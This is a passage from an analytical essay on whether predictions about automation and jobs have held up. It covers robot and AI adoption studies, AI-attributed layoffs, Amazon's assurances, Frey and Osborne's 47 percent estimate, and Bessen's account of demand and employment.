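Acemoglu and colleagues measured what happened to competitors by comparing firms in the same main industry that sold different mixes of products, and so faced different amounts of competition from firms with robots. A firm's employment fell by 2.5 percent when the share of its market held by robot adopters was 10 percentage points higher.

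In the economists' sample, adopters held about 20 percent of the market on average. The adopters' growth raised industry employment by 0.7 percent, but their competitors' job losses were between five and six times as large and lowered it by 3.9 percent. The economists put the net effect at a 3.2 percent fall.

These numbers are less certain than they look. Firms that expect to grow are more likely to buy robots, so some of the adopters would have expanded anyway. If they took customers from competitors for other reasons, such as better products, the study may also overestimate the competitors' losses caused by robots. The calculation leaves out jobs that cheaper goods might create in other industries. The study is still a good reason not to treat an employer's own headcount as evidence about its industry. MIT News quotes the research team's explanation that early adopters expand "at the expense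 of their competitors whose costs are not going down".

Amazon's growth may also have come at the expense of jobs elsewhere. Its holiday hiring reached a record in 2026 while the rest of American retail was cutting back. Critics have long blamed it for job losses in shops, although KQED found the data unclear, and shops would have lost customers to the internet even without warehouse robots. Amazon's million new jobs don't show whether retail and warehousing together employ more people than they would have without its machines.

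### Companies that spend heavily on AI

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) found in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* that the companies that spend most on AI also add staff after adopting it. They matched payments to AI suppliers with staff records at 21,559 American firms. The payments came from Ramp, a company that processes corporate cards and bills, and the staff records came mostly from online professional profiles. Among firms that adopted AI, the third that spent the most on it per employee had 10.2 percent more staff on average over the next two years than they would have had otherwise. Their entry-level staff grew by 12 percent. The other adopters showed no clear change.

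The researchers concluded that their results "counter predictions that AI adoption will lead to broad job loss". That conclusion is too strong, partly because the firms that grew were small. Employment rose among the heavy spenders, which had 27 employees on average, compared with 193 at firms that spent less. Multiplying by the number of firms in each group gives about 44,000 employees at the heavy spenders and 768,000 at the others, so only about one in twenty people at the adopting firms worked in the group that grew.

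Heavy spenders were also growing quickly before they bought AI, at a median of 8.9 percent a year, while firms that never adopted it grew by 1.6 percent. To account for this, Kharazian and colleagues compared each heavy spender with others that would adopt AI later. For the comparison to be fair, the two groups should have been growing at similar rates before the first one adopted. In three of the eleven earlier months they checked, the difference was so large that chance alone would produce it in about one month in twenty.

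The amounts spent are another reason for doubt. A typical heavy spender initially paid about $34 per employee a month for AI, or roughly $11,000 a year for the whole firm. A 10 percent increase in its staff would be 2.7 people, whose salaries would total about $340,000. By the end of the second year the estimated increase was 57 percent, though this was based on a small number of firms. It seems more likely that much of the growth had another cause, such as a start-up raising money and spending it on both software and staff, than that AI made these companies productive enough to hire on that scale.

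If the heavy spenders in the French study won business from firms that had not yet adopted AI, some of the 10 percent gap would come from those firms' losses. The study doesn't estimate these losses, so it can't show whether AI raised or lowered employment across an industry.

Some losses may also fall on people who were never on the payroll. A company could keep a promise not to replace its employees with AI and still stop hiring freelance translators. Kharazian and colleagues describe earlier research by Stevens on firms that relied on online marketplaces for freelancers. After ChatGPT appeared, the firms that had spent the most on freelancers adopted AI more intensively and cut their freelance spending. For each dollar they cut, they spent about three cents more on AI.

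### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Some companies have instead announced that AI is replacing people, and these announcements deserve as much suspicion as assurances that jobs are safe. American employers attributed 87,714 job cuts to AI in the first five months of 2026, or 22 percent of all the cuts they announced, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (cited in Ellison, 2026).

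The count of job cuts attributed to AI depends on the reasons companies give, and companies have motives to exaggerate AI's role. One with weak sales, or one that hired too many people a few years ago, may prefer to tell investors that it has become more efficient. "Because of AI" can mean that software now does the work, but companies may also use the phrase for jobs that have not been automated, because managers expect software to do the work soon or because the company needs the money for computers.

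*Firm Data on AI* reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their own firms over the previous three years. This suggests that replacement was still unusual when they answered, and that a company claiming to have replaced workers with AI should have to show which work the software took over. AI may still have caused the announced layoffs, since a small number of large companies could have made most of the cuts, and the survey covered earlier years, when AI was less capable.

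Companies can also have reasons to understate automation's role. The Amazon documents discussed replacing "robot" with "cobot", which implies working with people, and avoiding the words "automation" and "AI" when discussing robotics. Amazon said it did not insist that executives avoid any terms. An official count based on what companies say could therefore be too low as well as too high. *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again* (James, 2026) reported that Amazon cut hundreds of jobs in its retail and human resources divisions in December 2026, but the kind of work involved was not enough to show whether AI was the cause.

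If a company lays people off because of AI and soon has to hire replacements, its claim that AI could replace them was wrong or at least premature. According to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026), the advisory firm Forrester found that 55 percent of employers regretted laying people off for AI and predicted that employers would quietly reverse half of those layoffs. Gartner, another advisory firm, predicted that by 2029 companies would rehire 30 percent of the people they had laid off because of AI, according to *Replacing workers with AI?* (Woollacott, 2026).

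Despite the title of Stan's article, these forecasts are not evidence that companies have rehired anyone. An employer can regret a layoff because it damaged morale, yet not want to refill the position. The forecasts also conflict, with Forrester expecting the jobs to return at much lower wages or in other countries and Gartner expecting the new arrangements to cost employers far more. Both firms sell advice to companies making these decisions.

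Even if the forecasts come true, many laid-off workers will not get their jobs back. If Gartner's 30 percent applied to the 87,714 announced cuts, about 26,000 people would get their jobs back and about 61,000 would not. If Forrester is right, employers will "reverse" many layoffs by having someone in another country do the work. That would show that AI could not do the job alone, but the original worker would still have lost it.

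Better evidence would be a company's own figures on how many people it dismissed, how many it later hired for the same tasks, and where and at what pay it hired them. It would also help to know whether the AI system was already doing the work when the layoffs took place.

### Which assurances can people check?

Amazon's recent public statements are very hard to test. Tye Brady, its chief roboticist, said in 2025 that the company wanted to eliminate every "menial, mundane, and repetitive job", but that "we will never run out of things to do for our employees". Amazon could say this whether it had ten employees or a million. *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025) explains that Brady was distinguishing workers from the tasks they had long done. *No Guarantee Jobs Will Remain In Amazon's Robot Rollout* (Church) reports that Amazon still maintains that robots won't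 replace its workers, but that its chief technologist refuses to guarantee that all the jobs will remain.

In October 2026, Mohammed Khan, a manager at the Tracy warehouse, said he could not predict whether robots would eventually replace the jobs there, including his own, according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026).

Other statements are much easier to check.

| Statement | What would show that it was false |
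|---|---|
| Robots have harmed no Amazon employee (2014) | Personnel records, which outsiders can't see |
| Robots won't replace Amazon's employees (2014 and 2015) | Unclear, since it has no date and "replace" could mean dismissing people or hiring fewer |
| Amazon will hire more than 300,000 people for the holidays (2026) | A count of the people it hired |
| Stone Mountain will need up to 1,200 fewer workers (internal, 2025) | The number of workers after the refit |
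| 1,785 New York newspaper workers will keep their jobs for life (1974) | A single dismissal for lack of work |

The typesetters' guarantee is the only one of these that workers could enforce, but it protected particular people rather than their occupation. A promise of "no layoffs" has the same limitation. The syrup maker Torani has gone 103 years without a layoff, according to Stan, a claim that former employees could dispute if it were untrue. But a company can still shrink through attrition without laying anyone off.

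A revised European directive may make employers explain layoffs of this kind earlier. Stan reports that it will require companies to consult workers before the layoffs, with financial penalties for those that don't. This would give workers information and time, but a company could consult them properly and still cut their jobs.

The most precise statements about automation have often been internal ones, such as AT&T's projection for its operators and the Amazon planners' figure for how many hires they hoped to avoid. An employer that wants the public to believe its assurances could publish similar figures for how many people it expects to employ, by job, place and year, and say whether it will replace workers who leave. Amazon had almost 1.2 million American workers in October 2025. Anyone can compare that number with its workforce in 2027 and 2033, but working out how many jobs the robots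 have replaced will also require an estimate of how much more Amazon is selling.

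## Have predictions of mass replacement been more accurate?

The stock analyst who contradicted Amazon's assurances in 2014 was wrong for at least eleven years. Broader predictions that machines would put much of the population out of work have been less accurate still. Some forecasters were fairly good at predicting which occupations would shrink, but they expected the losses much too soon and paid little attention to jobs that might appear elsewhere.

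### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 a group of academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. Two of the revolutions were in weapons and human rights. The third was "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The group believed cybernation would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). Since most people got their income from a job, it wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

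The committee declined to say exactly how fast this would happen, but it made some testable claims. It expected productivity to grow faster than in 1961–63, when output per hour rose by more than 3.5 percent a year. It saw no prospect of a substantial fall in Black unemployment. It also predicted "no significant job creation" in the private sector in the coming years if cybernation spread through the service industries, as many experts expected.

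These fears had some basis. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent since 1960, and the committee estimated that more than 8 million people wanted work, twice the official figure. It credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962.

But unemployment fell to about 4 percent by early 1966 and 3.5 percent later in the decade. Young, unskilled and Black workers, whom the committee considered especially vulnerable, gained more than their share of the new jobs. Total employment rose from about 70 million in 1964 to about 97 million in 1980. Government would have had to nearly quadruple its workforce to account for that increase, and it did not. Productivity growth slowed in the 1970s instead of speeding up.

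### The commission's reply

When the White House answered the memorandum in April 1964, it mentioned that Johnson had asked Congress for a commission on technology and the economy. Congress created one that August. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, Joseph Beirne of the telephone workers' union, and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendations about computers because his company sold them.

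The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress' *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) contains the best-known reply to fears of mass replacement, that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The commission acknowledged that machines had put particular people out of work, but blamed the high general level of unemployment on weak demand. For unemployment to stay level,

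growth in output = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − fall in hours per worker

The economy had to grow by 4 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising, because output per hour was rising by 2.8 percent a year and the labour force by 1.5 percent, while working hours were falling by about 0.3 percent. It grew by only 2.4 percent a year between 1953 and 1960, and unemployment rose. It then grew by slightly more than 4.5 percent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 percent to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965.

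Tax cuts that began in early 1964 helped to show whether machines had made millions of people unemployable. If machines had done so, extra spending would have raised prices or kept more machines busy without getting those people hired. Employers did hire them. The Vietnam War also added to demand, so the tax cuts don't explain all of the hiring, but the hiring still showed that the jobless were employable.

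The commission also projected that 88.7 million people would have jobs in 1975, which meant adding nearly 1.7 million a year. The country did add jobs at about that rate between 1964 and 1980. The commission assumed that unemployment would be 3 percent in 1975 because it believed the public and its officials would not tolerate another period of slow growth, but a recession pushed the actual rate above 8 percent.

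"Jobs, not work" is a claim about the whole economy, and it is little comfort to workers in a particular occupation. The commission noted that coal mining had lost 46 percent of its jobs in the seven years to 1954. It warned that nonwhite unemployment in 1975 would still be about two and a half times the overall rate even if nonwhite workers kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace. It also recommended a minimum family income and a programme of public jobs. The committee and the commission disagreed sharply about the future of employment, but less about how to help people who had already lost out.

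In his slides *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, Handel lists the 1964 scare as one of several that followed the same course. People worried about machines in the 1930s, around 1960, in the early 1990s and after the 2008 financial crisis, and each time a strong job market eventually followed. Handel thinks people mistook a recession or a slow recovery for a lasting effect of technology. This persuasively explains the timing of the fears, but a boom ten years later doesn't prove that machines had nothing to do with the original unemployment.

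### The 47 percent estimate

In *The Future of Employment*, the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013) made the most famous recent estimate, that about 47 percent of American employment was at risk from computers. Frey is the economist who later studied how Google Translate affected translators' jobs.

*The Future of Employment* started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the skills and tasks of each occupation. With a group of machine learning researchers, the paper labelled 70 occupations based on their descriptions, giving each a 1 if computers could do it and a 0 if not. An occupation got a 1 only if the labellers thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

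They then needed a way to judge the rest. They chose nine O*NET measures of abilities and conditions that they expected to give computers trouble:

- finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces
- originality and knowledge of the fine arts
- social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others

A classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, looked for patterns linking these nine scores to the 70 labels. It then gave each of 702 occupations a score *f*, which it converted into a probability:

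probability of the label "automatable" = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70 percent, the threshold for "high risk". Frey and Osborne added up the jobs in every occupation above the threshold and got 47 percent of the total.

The probability therefore estimates how the researchers would have labelled the occupation, not the share of jobs that will disappear. The method does not account for what the machines would cost, whether employers would buy them, or what new jobs might appear. A passage that Handel quotes describes the 47 percent of jobs as "potentially automatable" over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two".

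Careful readers have nevertheless treated the number as a forecast of job losses. Handel's own 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls it a forecast of a 47 percent decline in jobs over 20 years. Frey and Osborne are partly to blame, since a phrase like "a decade or two" suggests results by the early 2030s. But employment figures can't test their estimate as they defined it. That would require checking whether machines can now do every task in those occupations, even where nobody has bought the machines.

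The number also depends heavily on the method. Other researchers who looked at individual workers' tasks put only 9 percent of American jobs at high risk. For Austria, estimates have ranged from 9 to 54 percent. Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, asked 35 experts about 100 common Austrian occupations and fed the answers into different statistical models. They found that earlier studies disagreed mostly because they used different models. Models that use yes-or-no labels put far more jobs at high risk than models that use fractions.

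Suppose 60 percent of experts think computers could take over each of ten similar occupations. If a researcher records the majority view as a "yes" for each, a classifier will learn that such occupations are almost certainly automatable, and all ten will pass the 70 percent threshold. If the researcher records the same opinions as 0.6 instead, none will pass.

### Which occupations shrank, and how fast

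Frey and Osborne's index was still a useful guide to which occupations would do badly, even though it was built from only nine measures and 70 opinions. Atalay compared it with changes in the shares of 100 broad occupational groups between 2010 and 2019. The index explained 18.5 percent of the variation in growth, and the Bureau's projections explained 25.6 percent. Together they explained 33.9 percent, 8.3 percentage points more than the projections alone.

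It is less clear that the index provided any new information. It is closely correlated (0.79) with an older measure of how routine an occupation's tasks are, and routine office and factory work had been declining for decades. A forecaster in 2010 who expected this decline to continue might have done almost as well.

The changes Atalay found were also slow. Over the nine years, groups with an index of 0 increased their share of the workforce by about 10 percent on average, while groups with an index of 1 lost about 12 percent of theirs. Total employment grew by more than a tenth over the same period, so even the groups that looked certain to be automatable kept roughly the same number of jobs.

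Handel estimates that Frey and Osborne's high-risk category will shrink by only 2 to 4 percentage points as a share of employment between 2010 and 2030. He works for the agency whose projections he was defending, but Frey and Osborne's ratings of roofers, fashion models and personal care aides as highly automatable are hard to defend in any case. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2017 that their index seemed to imply that the number of grounds and maintenance workers would fall from a million to 50,000, although no robots were doing their jobs. Brooks was reading a probability as a rate of job loss, but he was right to ask for evidence that the machines existed. The number of landscaping and groundskeeping workers was almost exactly the same in 2018 as in 2008, at 1.2 million.

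In his 2022 article, Handel compiled a list of threatened occupations from Frey and Osborne and other writers on automation. He divided the list into occupations that older computing had already affected and those that only AI and advanced robots were likely to affect.

| Occupations cited as at risk | Jobs in 2008 | Jobs in 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly from AI and robots | 13.3 million | 15.2 million | +13.9% |
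| Also from older computing | 17.9 million | 18.3 million | +2.7% |
| All US occupations | 150.9 million | 161.0 million | +6.6% |

Occupations threatened only by the new machines grew twice as fast as average. In 2012, a San Francisco start-up demonstrated a machine that could supposedly make 350 hamburgers an hour, and some people concluded that fast food might lose a quarter to a half of its jobs by around 2030. Employment of fast food and counter workers rose by 30 percent between 2008 and 2018. Over the same decade, the number of maids and housekeepers fell by just 0.3 percent, although robot vacuum cleaners had been on sale since 2002. Growth was weaker in occupations such as telemarketing and programming, which the internet, offshoring and call-blocking had already been affecting for years.

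This suggests that the writers misjudged the timing, but it is weak evidence about present-day AI because the data end in 2018. Some of Handel's reassurance is already out of date. Handel described code-writing software as often failing or needing human correction, and relied on the Bureau's projection of rapid growth in jobs for translators, which now looks much too high.

Forecasts of what machines would be able to do have also often been too early, though not always wrong. In 1958 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world's best chess player within ten years, and it took about forty. Handel's slides also list a 2009 forecast by Shane Legg of DeepMind, that AI would reach roughly human level around 2028, as an example of the field's overconfidence. That forecast looks much less extravagant at the end of 2026. Forecasts can also underestimate machines. Frey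 and Osborne thought that work requiring a high degree of creativity was unlikely to be automated in the coming decades, and they cited chatbots' failure to pass for people as evidence that social tasks were hard for computers. Language models have since made both judgements look doubtful, so the index may be a poor guide to which occupations AI will affect next.

### Early errors and late ones

Most occupations don't collapse, which makes complement claims easier to get right than replacement claims. The Bureau of Labor Statistics article follows 669 occupations from 1999 to 2018, and its figures show how often each kind of claim would have been right if people had made it about occupations at random. Only about one occupation in eight lost more than 45 percent of its jobs, and those occupations had employed just 6 percent of workers in 1999. By contrast, nearly two-thirds of occupations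 either grew or lost no more than 5 percent of their jobs. Somebody who reassured every worker in 1999 would have been right far more often than somebody who told them all to expect replacement, without knowing anything about machines. (Not all the losses were due to technology, since trade and offshoring also contributed.)

People who predict replacement therefore deserve more credit when they are right about a particular occupation. AT&T's engineers deserve a great deal of credit for their projection about telephone operators. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists was also specific, but ten years later it has failed.

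The two kinds of claim also tend to look wrong at different times. A prediction of replacement usually looks least accurate in its first decade or two, while employers are still installing the machines and demand may be growing. A claim that machines will help workers may look very accurate over that period and fail later, as it would have for typesetters after the Linotype.

Both claims may be wrong for many years. If the Bureau's latest projection is correct, there will be 42 percent fewer bank tellers in 2035 than in 1980. The occupation will hardly be intact, but a 1980 prediction that most of the jobs would disappear will still be wrong after 55 years. The same prediction made in 2006 will be right by 2035, when there will be 52 percent fewer tellers than in 2006.

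## What separates the claims that held from those that failed?

Most of the reassuring predictions about machines and jobs looked right after about ten years, but several look worse now. Three of the eleven dated predictions in the table, those from AT&T's engineers, the stock analyst Michael Pachter and Geoffrey Hinton, were that machines would replace workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics promised nothing about machines in its projections, but workers could have relied on those projections much as they could on the reassuring predictions.

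| Who and when | What they expected | About ten years later | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T engineers, 1917 | Dial equipment would remove up to 80 percent of operators in large cities | National total still rising | Right: conversion cut young women's operator jobs by 50 to 80 percent |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1971 | 337,000 bank tellers by 1980 | 506,000 | 339,200 in 2025 |
| New York newspapers, 1974 | 1,785 workers would keep their jobs for life | Guarantee in force, Linotypes gone | Protected those workers, but not the occupation |
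| Martin Kay, 1980 | Full machine translation would not meet real needs | Right | Doubtful: nearly 30 percent of Chinese translation tasks now involve no human |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2006 | 689,000 tellers by 2016 | 502,700 | 339,200 in 2025 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2010 | 7 percent more telemarketers by 2020 | Almost half gone by 2019 | Wrong |
| Amazon, 2014 | Robots would not replace its employees | Far more employees | Internal plans to avoid over 600,000 hires by 2033 |
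| Michael Pachter, 2014 | People would lose warehouse jobs to robots | Wrong at Amazon | Too soon to say |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI would outperform radiologists within five or ten years, so training should stop | About 10 percent more radiologists | Too soon to say |
| International Federation of Translators, by 2016 | Enough work for translators who did not feel threatened | More US jobs, but pay has fallen behind | Too soon to say |
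| Curtis Langlotz, 2017 | AI would not replace radiologists | More radiologists, better paid | Too soon to say |

Economists have offered several explanations for why some jobs survive automation. None of them sorts all eleven predictions correctly.

### Demand that runs out

Bessen's account of cotton cloth, in which cheaper goods create jobs only until people have enough of them, may apply to other industries. He tested it in *Automation and Jobs* (2017) on long records of American cloth, steel and car production. His later chapter on AI gives rough estimates of the elasticity of demand at the start and end of each record. The last two columns below show the employment formula's results for a 10 percent rise in output per worker, assuming that prices fall in proportion.

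| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity | Change in jobs, early | Change in jobs, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | +11% | −9% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | +27% | −8% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | +73% | −8% |

Bessen explains the fall in elasticity by ranking the uses people have for a product. People buy cloth for every use that is worth more to them than the price, so early price cuts add many new uses and later cuts add only a few minor ones.

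A simple version shows how this makes employment rise and then fall. Suppose people buy e^(−*p*) units at price *p*, where 1 unit is the amount they would take if the product were free. The elasticity of demand then equals *p*. If labour is the only cost and wages stay the same, labour per unit falls in proportion to the price, so employment is proportional to *p* × e^(−*p*). Employment rises from 0.15 to 0.37 as the price drops from 3 to 1, then falls to 0.09 as the price drops to 0.1, even if the technology improves at the same rate throughout.

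The speed of automation doesn't seem to determine whether it destroys jobs. Bessen points out that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when employment was rising and when it was falling. American steelmakers employed over 500,000 production workers in 1958 and 100,000 in 2011. Car manufacturing jobs peaked almost a century after textile jobs, because cars became affordable much later.

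Bessen's model accounts for at least 98 percent of the variation in demand for each product. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two series that both rise for a century will often fit closely whatever the cause. Trade also eliminated some of the jobs, from 1982 in steel and 1995 in textiles. Predicting something new is a better test of the model. If demand for manufactured goods is now mostly satisfied, computers should have eliminated more jobs in manufacturing than elsewhere. Bessen found this pattern between 1984 and 2007, with significant losses in manufacturing and a weak increase in other industries.

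Rising demand helps explain why the Bureau's 1971 projection for tellers was too low, why radiologists are doing well and why Amazon kept hiring, but it doesn't explain what happened to telephone operators or translators. People also made far more telephone calls and translated far more text, but machines handled most of the increase.

Growing demand may also come too late for existing workers, or create jobs they can't get. British cotton production grew enormously, but for at least the first two decades of the nineteenth century the factories did not grow fast enough to employ many of the handloom weavers, according to the MIT Stone Center (2026). Machines had already taken over spinning, the main related trade, and repairing power looms required few people. In 1820 Britain still had twice as many handloom weavers as factory workers. Mechanised weaving did create jobs in the industry, but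 promising this to the weavers would have misled most of them.

### How much of the job the machine covers

If a machine does 90 percent of the work, output has to grow tenfold to keep the same number of people employed. If it does 98 percent, output has to grow fiftyfold, and if it does all of the work, no amount of growth is enough. This is why Bessen argues that the economic difference between mostly and completely automating a job can be critical.

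Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made an optimistic case for partial automation in May 2026. If AI does 90 percent of a job, he said, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers in this position might instead have less work to do, so clients would need fewer of them. The outcome depends partly on demand and partly on how the tasks fit together.

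Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* models jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so one bad step spoils the result. Suppose a worker splits the day between two tasks and does each at a quality of 0.5, for a result of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, the worker can spend the whole day on the other and raise its quality to 1. The result doubles to 0.5, although the machine is no better than the worker was. Automating the second task at a quality of 0.5 would bring the result back to 0.25. The last task is the hardest to automate because the machine has to match a person who is giving it full attention.

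This supports the claim that AI will free workers to concentrate on what matters, but it doesn't guarantee that the protection will last. Once a machine can do the last remaining task well enough, the worker adds nothing to the result. Gans and Goldfarb also find that it can make sense for firms to automate several tasks at once, so a job might change little for years and then change abruptly.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a related reason why AI has tended to assist workers. When full automation is expensive or unreliable, firms automate part of the job and move people to the rest. But engineers are trying to make full automation cheaper and more reliable. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a theoretical model of wages, automation raises pay while it covers a modest share of tasks, then lowers pay as it covers more. Wages collapse in the model if task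 complexity has a limit, because machines eventually do every task, but they can rise forever if enough very complex tasks always remain.

How much of a task the machine handles explains the outcomes in the table better than demand does. Dial telephones handled entire local calls, whereas radiology software and cash machines left people with plenty to do. The outcome seems to depend mainly on whether each additional scan, call or document still takes some of a worker's time.

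There are exceptions. Telemarketing collapsed without machines making the sales calls, and the New York newspapers honoured their guarantee even though computers had taken over nearly all the work.

Coverage is also hard to judge in advance. In 2013, Frey and Osborne's group labelled 70 occupations and judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 of them, including accountants, loan officers and couriers. Three years later, Bessen noted that none had been fully automated. Three years is a short test, but the group was describing technology that it thought already existed.

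### When customers no longer need the service

Workers can also lose their jobs to a technology that doesn't do their tasks, if it lets customers manage without them. The cash machine took over a teller's tasks, while mobile banking gave customers less reason to visit the branch. Travel agents lost work even faster. The United States had almost 270,000 of them in 1990, and more than four in five of those jobs have since disappeared, according to Brookings. Websites let people search for flights and hotels themselves, which was enough to displace agents even without advice as good as theirs.

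Workers can lose their jobs to a change that needs very little technology. Oks recalls that shops employed clerks to fetch goods until supermarkets had customers fetch their own. Bessen doesn't count self-service as automation, because it moves the work to someone else without necessarily reducing it, and he sees no particular reason to expect it to cause major job losses overall. He may be right about the economy as a whole, but a clerk still loses the job when customers take over the work.

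Changes of this kind help explain why the Bureau's projections for tellers in 2006 and telemarketers in 2010 went wrong. But the explanation is easy to abuse, because after almost any decline one can find something that customers stopped needing. For example, one could attribute the decline of newspaper typesetters to better machines or to a new way of working in which nobody retyped the reporter's copy. To use this explanation in a forecast, a forecaster has to name the alternative beforehand and explain why customers would prefer it.

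### Rules and licences

Radiologists and translators have both faced much better software since about 2016, but radiologists' pay has risen strongly while translators' has fallen behind. One difference is that insurers require a physician's final reading of a scan, whereas most clients are free to use a machine translation without anyone's approval. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) gives liability and regulation the same importance as cost, demand, workers' acceptance and the expense of reorganising the workplace.

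The comparison can't show how much the rules matter, because the two occupations differ in other ways too. A missed cancer can kill someone, while a clumsy sentence on a website usually does little harm. Even without the rules, many hospitals would probably want a doctor to check the scan.

Rules that restrict automation have also helped workers only while they lasted. New York's printers had a contract that restricted automation, and once publishers paid to end those restrictions, they could quickly replace Linotypes. In banking, however, states helped workers by loosening their branching laws, which gave banks a reason to hire tellers. Anyone relying on a legal barrier is therefore predicting what will happen in politics, and should say who might want to remove the barrier and what they would have to give up to do so.

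### Gains for one occupation, losses for another

Bessen's 2016 study of 317 American occupations between 1980 and 2013 is the best attempt to measure how computers moved work between occupations. He reported extra growth of 1.7 percent a year for an occupation with average computer use, meaning that 42 percent of its workers used computers. The estimate falls to 1.06 percent without an adjustment for how easily employers could move the work abroad. Even that is large compared with average growth of 1.2 percent a year.

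Some of that growth came at the expense of other occupations in the same industry. Typists are a plausible example, since word processors let managers do their own typing. The net gain of 0.45 percent a year depends on the same adjustment, and without it Bessen could not distinguish the net effect from zero. He found no sign of large overall losses, but the evidence for an overall gain is weak.

The gains were also uneven across occupations. Only 17 percent of workers in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations used computers, compared with 70 percent in the highest-paid quarter. For the lowest-paid quarter, the net association was a loss of 0.43 percent a year, which would add up to about 13 percent over 33 years. Pay also became more unequal within occupations, perhaps because some people learned the new skills and others didn't.

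Bessen doesn't claim to have proved that these associations are causal. He checked whether fast-growing occupations were simply quicker to adopt computers, and found that growth in one decade did not predict computer use in the next. But he had to drop 24 occupations that the census did not record in every year. They employed less than 3 percent of workers, though they may have included some of the jobs that computers affected most.

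Professional bodies usually speak for the occupation most likely to gain. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows how a firm might keep its most expert job intact while eliminating the less expert job beside it. A body representing the experts could then truthfully say that automation had replaced none of its members. Automation can also affect generations differently. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* cites an estimate that each additional industrial robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs, while local employment held steady because services grew. Existing factory workers in such areas may have kept their jobs, but fewer young people could get factory work.

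### What the speaker wants

Employers, professional bodies and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would all have reasons to sound reassuring even if most of the jobs were about to disappear. Employers want their staff to keep working and to cooperate with the new equipment. Professional bodies want students to enter the field and clients to respect it, and the Bureau wants to keep speculation out of official figures.

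An assurance is informative only if the speaker would have been less likely to give it if it were false. If a company always tells its staff that machines will help them, hearing it again should not change anyone's mind, even though the company may well be right.

The Bureau's favourable projections for 1984–95 were weak evidence that an occupation would grow, though the Bureau has little to gain by pleasing anyone. It gave them to 93% of the occupations that grew and 68% of those that shrank, a ratio of only about 1.4. Assurances from an employer or professional body that gives them more freely should be even weaker evidence.

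Warnings about job losses deserve the same scrutiny, because a union leader may exaggerate the danger to get a better contract and an AI company may do so to make its product sound powerful. Gans notes that Amodei's remark about the last 10 percent was more optimistic than his earlier warnings about office jobs. He cites a Fortune article that linked softer statements by Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to their companies' plans to go public. Both men may have changed their minds for good reasons, but the change would be stronger evidence if it didn't also suit their interests.

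Statements are more useful when money depends on them. AT&T's engineers and Amazon's planners were advising people who would spend money based on their figures, not trying to reassure workers. The New York publishers gave their printers a guarantee that would cost the publishers money whether they kept it or broke it. Outsiders rarely see internal forecasts when they would be most useful.

### What insiders know

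People inside an occupation can fairly reply that outsiders underestimate the work. Hinton thought of radiologists as people who read scans, while Langlotz knew how many rare conditions they had to recognise. Pachter thought robots would obviously take warehouse jobs, but Amazon knew it had automated only the walking those jobs involved.

AT&T's experience supports this reply. Feigenbaum and Gross found that connecting two telephone lines, which looks like a simple, separate task, affected nearly every other activity in the business because the company had built its whole system around operators. AT&T had to adapt both the machines and the company before automation could work, and even then dial equipment was profitable only in larger markets. An outsider who saw an early automatic switch could easily have expected the change decades too soon.

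Bell's managers were probably right that a machine could not match an operator's service, but they were wrong to think that customers would always need that service for an ordinary local call.

Insiders seem to be better at explaining why automation will be difficult than at predicting how long it will stay difficult. They may also know little about what substitutes customers will accept or how much more they will buy. Their statements are most useful when they are specific. If a radiologist says that software misses a particular group of diseases, developers know what to improve and others can check the claim. Gans suggests asking which tasks AI can do, what expertise the remaining work requires and whether demand will expand. An insider's answers to such questions are much more useful than an assurance that people will always matter.

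### A small and unusual sample

Eleven predictions are too few to settle which of the five explanations is best. Even if each explanation were simply present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations. The explanations also overlap. Radiologists' success supports three of them at once, because demand for scans grew while software could do only narrow tasks and the law required a physician. Several of the predictions also concern the same occupation.

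People remember these cases because they make good stories. Tellers are famous because they seemed to keep their jobs despite a machine named after them. In October 2016, Bessen suggested that the cash machine might be "more a representative example than an exception" among computer technologies, but by the Bureau's count there were already 17 percent fewer tellers than in 2006. The choice of dates can also help a story last. A Vanguard commentary in Fortune (2026) correctly describes teller employment as broadly stable from 1980 through 2010, but most of the decline came after 2010.

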